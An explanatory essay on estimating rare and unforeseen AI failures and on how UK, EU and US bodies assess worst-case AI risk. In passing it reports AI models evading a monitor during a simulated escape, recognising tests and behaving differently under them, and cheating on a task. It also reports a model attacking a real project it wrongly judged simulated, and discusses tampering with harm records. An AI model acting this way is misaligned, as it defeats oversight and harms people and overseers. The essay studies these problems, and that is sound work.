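True omissions are harder to find. One good candidate is a result that Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a language model to write computer code with hidden security faults. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team showed a list of possible results to other researchers, who rated this one as highly surprising. Yet people had worried for decades that training might give a machine the wrong goals, so they had foreseen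 this kind of outcome but missed one way it could come about.

Forecasting records can't show how common such omissions are. The tournament could score participants only on the questions it included, and graders could assess *AI 2027* only on the predictions it contained. Errors of timing and magnitude would therefore dominate the record even if omissions were more common.

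## Estimating failures that testing has not shown

An airline that has flown a route 500 times without a crash knows that crashes there are fairly rare, but not that they are impossible. Statisticians have built on this reasoning to develop methods for estimating the chance of events nobody has seen yet. Each method assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones in a particular way, and most of these assumptions are doubtful for advanced AI.

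### Clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and testers try it *n* times without a failure. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can work out how large *p* would have to be for that chance to drop to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* tests with no failures, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

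After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A system with that failure rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate might be zero, but the tests can't show that. Testers would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a short test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small language models trained to refuse such requests. When they sampled one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

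The rule of three also requires independent tests. If 10,000 tests are slight variations on 100 prompts, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would give a bound of 3%. The rule also requires testers to notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Noticing failures may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a simulation in which researchers told models to escape from a restricted environment. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of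 Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

### Incidents of a new type

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers have already defined. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has recorded. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If *N* is the number of recorded incidents and *N*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, the estimate is

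*N*₁ / *N*

For example, if 12 of 100 recorded AI incidents are of types seen only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12%. This is because if we took each incident out of the record in turn and compared it with the other 99, 12 of the 100 would have no match, so they would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest.

This gives a probability for the residual category without asking anyone to guess what is missing from the list, which even professional mechanics did badly in the fault-tree study. But the estimate depends on how analysts define a type. If they sort the 100 incidents into five broad types, each type will probably appear several times and the estimate will be zero. If they define types in so much detail that no two incidents match, the estimate will be 100%.

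The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture of causes as past ones. Suppose that 20% of next year's incidents will involve abilities that no earlier system had, and that all of these will be of new types. If the old estimate still holds for the other 80%, the chance that an incident is of a new type is

(0.8 × 12%) + 20% ≈ 30%

The 12% comes from the old record, which has no information about the 20% or about how bad a new type of incident would be.

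### Forecasting from near misses

Both methods treat every clean test alike, but some clean tests come closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A request that succeeds one time in a thousand is more worrying than one that succeeds one time in a billion, though a single test would probably show a refusal in both cases.

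Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast failures. They call the chance that a request produces a certain behaviour its "elicitation probability". They measured it for a small set of requests and used the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

The prediction relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the far ends of very different distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, one of the three. On their scale, this means that the exponent of the highest probability, written as a power of ten, shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

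Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million (10⁻⁶) among 100 requests and one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and applying the same factor again gives each remaining row.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
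| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A tester who had seen only the first 1,000 requests would probably have recorded no failures, but could still predict that at least one request among 100,000 would cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted their line to the ten highest values in sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest value in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were very large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that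 extrapolated from typical requests.

They also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Here the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may act differently in a real task.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue beyond that range, but they could not check this. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so the experiments did not cover how real attackers change their methods when a request fails or how ordinary users find new uses for a model.

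Angell and colleagues later reduced the cost of measuring rare failures with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. Suppose the original model would give a certain harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered version gives it one time in ten. Researchers who sample 500 answers from the altered version will see the harmful one about 50 times. Each counts for only a thousandth, because the altered version is a thousand times as likely to produce it, and this gives the right probability:

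(50 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.0001

The same number of samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of harm by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one request does not reliably predict the probability for similar ones. Estimates for a whole set of requests did predict the average and worst results on requests the researchers had held back. But the altered model has to be capable of the same harmful answers as the original, and an automatic judge has to detect them. Harmful answers that the judge misses are counted as harmless, and taking more samples does not correct this error.

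### Looking inside the network

An engineer can calculate what load would make a bridge collapse without waiting for it to happen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar research programme for AI, which aims to use a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one.

The programme's example is an AI system that helps engineers and must never suggest something like a doomsday device. Suppose that a second program, a "catastrophe detector", flags a suggestion only if 20 internal measurements are all too high at once, and that a separate feature of the model controls each one. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

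(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

Nobody could find such a failure by sampling. But the calculation depends heavily on the features being independent. If all 20 respond to the same thing, such as any mention of weapons, they might all be active one time in a hundred.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. Real networks don't come with a list of relevant features, so the researchers describe the likely inputs as a probability distribution and estimate how each layer changes it, through to the detector's final yes or no. One version approximates every layer's output with a bell-shaped normal distribution, tracking the averages and how the numbers vary together. This is convenient, but a layer's output usually doesn't have that shape, and the error may be largest for the rare values that matter most.

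The method could be especially useful against a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, but perhaps too rarely for testers to see. Even a rough estimate could distinguish this model from an honest one if it detected that small probability of misbehavior.

So far the programme has produced more theory than usable estimates. The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not done better than importance sampling in experiments, and that it did not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both contributed to the programme, compared its approach with importance sampling for estimating how often small language models would produce a particular rare word. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best.

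### The most cautious plausible theory

All these methods estimate how often a system will fail over many uses. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, calls ordinary safety tests "spot checks" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He suggests assessing each action just before the system takes it.

He and his co-authors use the example of a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the correct member may be outvoted. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher than that. Since some theories fit the evidence much better than others, the real method considers only those that are still plausible.

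In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make this precise. They give each theory a starting probability and update it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it.

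Suppose there are four theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 3.8%. If α is 0.05, theories A, B and C are plausible but D is not, because its weight of 2% is less than 0.05 × 100%. Of the plausible theories, C gives the highest chance of harm, so the bound is 20%. A developer who rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one using the average but reject it using the bound. If α is 0.1, C is no longer plausible either, and the bound falls to 1%. If α is 0.01, D is plausible and the bound rises to 90%.

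The choice of α matters because the guarantee has a condition. Let δ be the chance of error that the developer will accept, and let *P*(true) be the starting probability of the true theory. The bound holds at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × *P*(true)

If δ is 5% and the true theory started with a probability of 1%, α has to be below 0.0005. If the true theory started at one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the method has to consider very improbable theories. If the true theory was not on the list at all, its starting probability was zero and no α is small enough. Unlike a physical limit such as the reservoir's, the guarantee therefore has the same weakness as a list of scenarios, because people cannot give a starting probability to a theory they have not thought of.

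Bengio hopes that, in practice, a neural network could represent an enormous range of theories for the list without people having to write them out. This would make it more likely that the list included a theory close to the truth. Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves before a risky decision.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game in which each of ten actions pays a random reward and too large a reward causes an explosion. A hidden rule determined the average rewards. The program was given all 1,024 possible rules, so the true one was certain to be among them. With a very small α, the safeguard prevented most explosions but also rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. With an α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. It would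 be hard to persuade developers to use a safeguard that forbids nearly everything, and Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the unsolved problems.

Another problem is how the system learns what harm is. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody *records* harm. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two. If an AI system tampers with the records, the second theory will fit the data better, and the safeguard could approve actions whose harm goes unrecorded. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the first tampering, so the safeguard could block it, provided the developer had defined tampering as a harm. Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for realistic theories, so a neural network would also have to approximate them, and the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the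 network's mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing is useful only if a system behaves much the same in tests as in use. Unlike a bridge under inspection, an AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A clean test record could be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but considers in 96% of them that it might be in a test. If we don't trust its behaviour in those cases, only 400 tests are left. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, which would allow 7.5 million failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000. Discarding the other 9,600 tests is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally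 would. But the new bound could also be too optimistic, because the remaining 400 tests may be unusually simple ones that gave the model no reason for suspicion.

Counting how often a model mentions a test would underestimate how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used tools that interpret the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse.

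The available evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, tests will make newer models look more honest than they are.

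But models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving the right purpose and giving a wrong one changed performance in opposite directions, which suggests that some models fail because they misjudge what the testers want.

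A model may also think that nothing it does in a test can hurt anyone. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was repeated in simulations, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Bad behaviour in a test is still a warning, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

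Since awareness of a test can make behaviour look better or worse, testers can't correct for it by multiplying the failure rate by a standard factor. They can compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only for behaviour that is common and harmless enough to observe there.

### Losses without an average

Even an exact failure rate would not be enough to calculate the expected harm, because some failures might do far more harm than others. For some distributions of harm, the average is infinite.

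Suppose that losses follow a power law, so that the probability of a loss greater than *x* is

*P*(loss > *x*) = *x*⁻ᵃ, for *x* of 1 or more

The smaller *a* is, the more slowly this probability falls. If *a* is 2, a loss greater than 100 has a probability of one in 10,000. If *a* is 0.5, the probability is one in ten. The average loss is finite only if *a* is greater than 1. To see what happens when *a* is 1 or less, we can cap losses, so that any loss above the cap counts as equal to it.

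| Cap on losses | Average loss if *a* = 2 | Average loss if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 19 |
| 10,000 | almost 2 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 2 | 1,999 |

When *a* is 2, the cap hardly matters, and an analyst can ignore the largest possible loss. When *a* is 0.5, the average grows tenfold each time the cap grows a hundredfold, so an analyst can't calculate the average without knowing the worst case. Records would not give much warning, because half of all losses would be below 4. In such a case, methods that multiply frequency by average loss, including dark speculation, can't be used without a cap.

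In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change creates a related problem, which he called the "dismal theorem". Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. On one common assumption, if people's consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to them. If their consumption falls to a thousandth, it is worth a million times as much. Weitzman also argued that scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability of a collapse in consumption falls only slowly as the collapse gets worse.

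Suppose the chance of consumption falling to a tenth is one in 10,000, and the chance of it falling to a thousandth is one in a million. To find how much each case adds to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, we multiply its probability by the value of the dollar:

(1/10,000) × 100 = 0.01
(1/1,000,000) × 1,000,000 = 1

The much less likely disaster adds a hundred times as much. If the pattern continues, worse disasters add still more, and the total is infinite. The calculation would then imply that people should give up almost everything they have now to protect the future. Weitzman instead thought people should put a limit on the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, but he pointed out that the answer would then depend mainly on the limit they chose, and climate data would be of little help in choosing it.

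The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition unrealistic, because it implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of extinction. People don't behave this way about asteroids. If the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, the total is finite. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require policy to fail, since governments could watch the warming and respond.

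Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions and not from the climate. But Weitzman's practical point does not depend on an infinity. Every average in the power-law table is finite, yet the cap still determines the average when *a* is 0.5. For AI, the average number of deaths is finite because deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but measures that include suffering or future generations have no agreed cap. Nordhaus's argument about policy is also weaker for AI, because a sudden loss of control might leave nobody able to respond.

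### From one model to a whole society

A bound on how often a model misbehaves does not limit how much harm the misbehaviour can do. The 300,000 failures that remain possible after 10,000 clean tests could all be rude replies, or they could include one that gives someone with a laboratory a workable plan for a pathogen.

The timing of failures also matters. If they are spread over a year, people can repair the damage from each one and perhaps correct the fault. But copies of a model share its faults. If a model had a fault that took effect on a certain date, no test before that date would reveal it. All the copies could then fail together, including any that a hospital kept as a backup.

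Bounds on separate systems also do not combine into a useful bound on all of them. Suppose 50 developers each prove that their system has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of the systems causes a catastrophe could then be as high as 50%. With 100 developers, the bound would be 100%, which rules nothing out. The real chance might be far lower, but these proofs would not show it. They would also not cover catastrophes that no single system causes, such as an attack planned by someone who gets a harmless-looking piece of the plan from each of five models.

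Gradual disempowerment could happen without any model failing. Each AI system that replaced a worker or an official could do the job well, pass every test and satisfy a safeguard like Bengio's, unless the safeguard's definition of harm included the loss of human influence.

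## How governments and AI companies assess the worst case

Governments have to plan for disasters without knowing how bad they could get. Most governments use a list of scenarios, so someone has to choose the scenarios, assign numbers to them and decide when to revise them. The United Kingdom is a good test case because it has published much of its method.

The National Security Risk Assessment is the UK government's classified account of the most serious emergencies the country could face. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is its public version.

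### The reasonable worst case

Each entry in the register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Worse outcomes are therefore possible. In the pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill, but the UK government notes that the true share could be higher. Excluding the extremes keeps planning affordable, since building a hospital bed for every resident would leave little money for anything else.

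A government department is responsible for each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact. Expert panels with independent chairs then review its assessment, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Outside review is useful because the department, which usually knows the subject best, may also have to prepare for whatever it puts in the scenario.

Likelihood and impact scores both run from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 25%. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A failure of the drinking-water supply also scores 5 for impact, and human extinction could score no higher. This limit hardly matters to emergency planners, who could do nothing after an extinction, but it makes the top score a poor guide to how bad a disaster could be.

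### What the UK leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the UK's rules for assessing risk exclude the kind that advanced AI poses, because they leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The government's documents only partly support this account.

An older edition of the official method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, required a credible possibility that the risk would occur within two years. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) applies the two-year period only to malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because these can change quickly. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years. An AI system that escaped human control without anybody intending it would presumably count as an accident.

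The floor of 1 in 100,000 a year comes from the same older edition. (At one point the document gives the figure as 0.00001%, but 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%.) Attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out and that the country was vulnerable to it. In the 2025 register, the lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, with no stated minimum.

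Most published estimates of human extinction from AI are above this floor anyway. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is

0.38% / 78 ≈ 0.005% a year, or about 1 in 20,000

This is five times the floor, and the experts' median of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year. The risk may not be spread evenly over time, so the figure for the next few years could be much lower.

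Another rule in the older edition, which probably matters more for AI, let officials exclude a risk because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This resembles Betz's strict rule for what counts as possible. A catastrophe with no precedent could fail such a test even if it were quite likely. Officials put the risks they excluded on a list for later review.

They could also leave out a scenario if its consequences were similar to those of a more likely one. The government accepts that no assessment can identify every risk, so it also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. This is sensible, because a generator works whatever caused the power cut. But it helps less with a consequence that no other risk shares, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off.

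The government used to reassess all the risks together, but it can now update any of them when the evidence changes. The new evidence often comes from past disasters. The 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, and its entry on power cuts takes account of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A kind of disaster that has never happened can't prompt an update in this way.

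### Planning for influenza

Before Covid-19, the UK had two main scenarios for new human diseases. One was an influenza pandemic, which in the 2019 assessment made 32.8 million people ill, half the population, and killed 820,000. The other was an emerging infectious disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based it on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that no scenario covered a pandemic of any disease except influenza.

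Covid-19 killed well over 200,000 people in the UK, far fewer than the 820,000 in the influenza scenario. Lockdowns and vaccines kept the death toll down, so it is not a measure of how bad the disease could have been. The government had planned for more deaths than occurred, but it was still unprepared because it had planned for a different pathway.

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The influenza scenario assumed that the disease would spread widely, so officials gave little thought to stopping it. The SARS scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the outbreak. Nobody had planned for a disease that needed national contact tracing, and the country had no system that could expand quickly enough to provide it.

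Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The Inquiry disagreed, because two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared within the previous two decades, which made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

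Her reply is a fair answer to anyone who demands a complete list, but it is less convincing here because one more scenario, a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, would have exposed the gap. The government says its approach now includes all five routes by which diseases spread, which is a manageable number.

The assessments also left out the harm a response could do. In April 2022 a government board noted that lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, and that nobody had fully assessed this risk beforehand.

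The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and give less weight to likelihood. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the government agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario and promised to make variations more prominent. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) announced a review of the method and a pilot study of the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 register still sets out a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk.

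### AI as a chronic risk

The UK separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which do damage gradually over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Government departments must still show how AI affects the acute risks they are responsible for, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier. AI therefore appears in the national risk register mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. The 2025 edition lists 89 risks, and loss of control over AI is not one of them.

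The UK government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks but gives no probabilities, because officials thought that probabilistic methods worked less well for problems with no clear beginning or end. The entry on AI discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, job losses and an arms race between countries, and mentions that AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It does not describe people losing control of AI systems.

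The government calls the analysis "a snapshot in time" and plans to publish another before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. The analysis could go out of date before then, since Cotra's forecast of AI abilities did so in seven weeks.

Gradual disempowerment could fit a chronic category, but the AI entry also leaves that out. A sudden loss of control would fit better among the acute risks. Other parts of the British state take loss of control seriously. The House of Lords Library quotes Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who wants security agencies to think now about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

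### Rules written for AI

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets these duties. The code names four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

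For each risk, the company writes scenarios, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it sets itself. It must update its report if it has reason to believe its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new abilities. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

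These rules avoid two weaknesses of the British approach, because they name loss of control and set a much shorter interval between assessments. But the code's central method is risk modelling that is "state of the art", a term the code doesn't define. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus among experts about what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore produce very different estimates for similar models and both comply.

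California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have to assess such risks and publish how they will reduce them.

The numbers in Senate Bill 53 set the threshold at which a company's duties begin. They are not estimates of how bad an AI disaster could be, since an accident that killed 51 people would cross the threshold, and so would human extinction. A low threshold helps regulators because it covers smaller disasters that might give warning of larger ones. But a company that has found a risk of more than 50 deaths still has to work out how many more people could die.

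The definition also requires the harm to come from a "single incident". Suppose copies of an AI system stole $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds. The total would be $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold, and a court would have to decide whether they counted as one incident. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to fit into the definition. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophic risks.

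A more basic objection is that sorting AI systems by risk assumes that somebody can estimate the risk. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm from some AI technologies. Numerical thresholds don't avoid this problem, because a developer applying a threshold of 50 deaths still has to judge in advance whether a new model could contribute to that many.

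### If-then commitments

Many AI companies have built their safety policies around "if-then commitments", under which a company applies safeguards it chose beforehand if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the company will not release it until filters block nearly all such requests. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities.

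If-then commitments need less prediction than a risk register. The company does not have to know when a model will gain the ability or how likely an attack is, because its response depends on the test result. Mengesha and colleagues compare such tests to tripwires, but they say the commitments only "partially escape" the need for prediction. Someone still has to foresee which abilities will be dangerous and which safeguards will work. The company also needs enough warning. If one model is well below the threshold and the next is well above it, the safeguards have to be ready before anyone tests the second model.

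A company can gain time by acting on what it expects. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of AI. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

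There is a good case for allowing this, because Anthropic's clearest tests had stopped detecting improvements by August, and a company that waited for a measurement might have waited too long. But allowing it also brings back the forecasting that if-then commitments were supposed to reduce. Outsiders can't check what a company sincerely expects as easily as they can repeat a test, so a company could avoid costly safeguards by forecasting slower progress. Anthropic did the opposite here, although METR's review of the company's August risk report had already found it plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

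If-then commitments also cover only the dangers that somebody has named. A test for help with pathogens won't detect a model that is unusually good at manipulating elections. Companies can reduce this problem by tying commitments to broad abilities, such as speeding up AI research, that would probably appear before many different dangers. The European code's duty to look for further risks also helps, but neither measure helps with a danger that nobody thinks to test for.

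Thresholds also differ substantially between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues report that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Part of the problem is that some policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in a person's ability to make a biological weapon, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues are too imprecise to enforce consistently. One company might consider a 20% improvement meaningful, while another might require 200%.

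Defenders can reply that it is useful for companies to try different thresholds because nobody yet knows which is right, and that critics can hold a company to even a vague public promise. This was a stronger defence when the models were less capable. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops at its threshold may lose customers to a rival that has set a higher one. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to make the thresholds consistent, check them and enforce them.

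The United States does not yet have common standards for assessing the worst case. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the underlying commitments are voluntary.

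### What the risk models lack

Even a perfect test of an AI system's abilities would not measure its risk. Touzet and colleagues stress that a test score is only one input to a risk estimate, which should give the probability and size of the harm. One method reviewed in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* combines the number of attempted attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.

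Suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack with three steps. Their chances of success are 10% at the first step, 50% at the second and 2% at the third, and a successful attack does $5 billion of damage. Then

10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 successful attacks a year
0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million a year

If an AI system raises the chance of success at the first step from 10% to 40%, the expected loss rises to $200 million a year. Even perfect help with that step could not raise it above $500 million, because most attacks would still fail later. Help with the third step could increase the loss much more, since raising its chance of success from 2% to 40% would bring the expected loss to $1 billion. A calculation like this can therefore show which step most needs defending, but not how bad an attack could be, because the $5 billion was an assumption.

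Few companies or researchers do the whole calculation. Touzet and colleagues found that most published work treats scenarios and estimates separately, so researchers tend to quantify what they can measure, even if it isn't the step that matters most. Older standards don't fill the gap. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems and apply to AI built for narrow tasks.

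Existing calculations usually treat their inputs as unrelated. That is rarely justified, because an AI system that doubles the chance of success at one step may well do the same at the others. In the example, doubling all three would multiply the expected loss by eight. A model with *n* inputs also has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairwise connections, which is 10 for five inputs and 45 for ten. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each factor affects the probability of others, can include these connections, but standard ones can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

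Better data would help, but some of it is becoming harder to get. To calculate how much AI helps cyber attackers, researchers need to know how often attacks would have succeeded without it. Records of attacks seldom show whether the attackers used AI, so this will be harder to work out as more attackers use it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests researchers may have to rely on experiments that compare volunteers who have access to AI with volunteers who don't.

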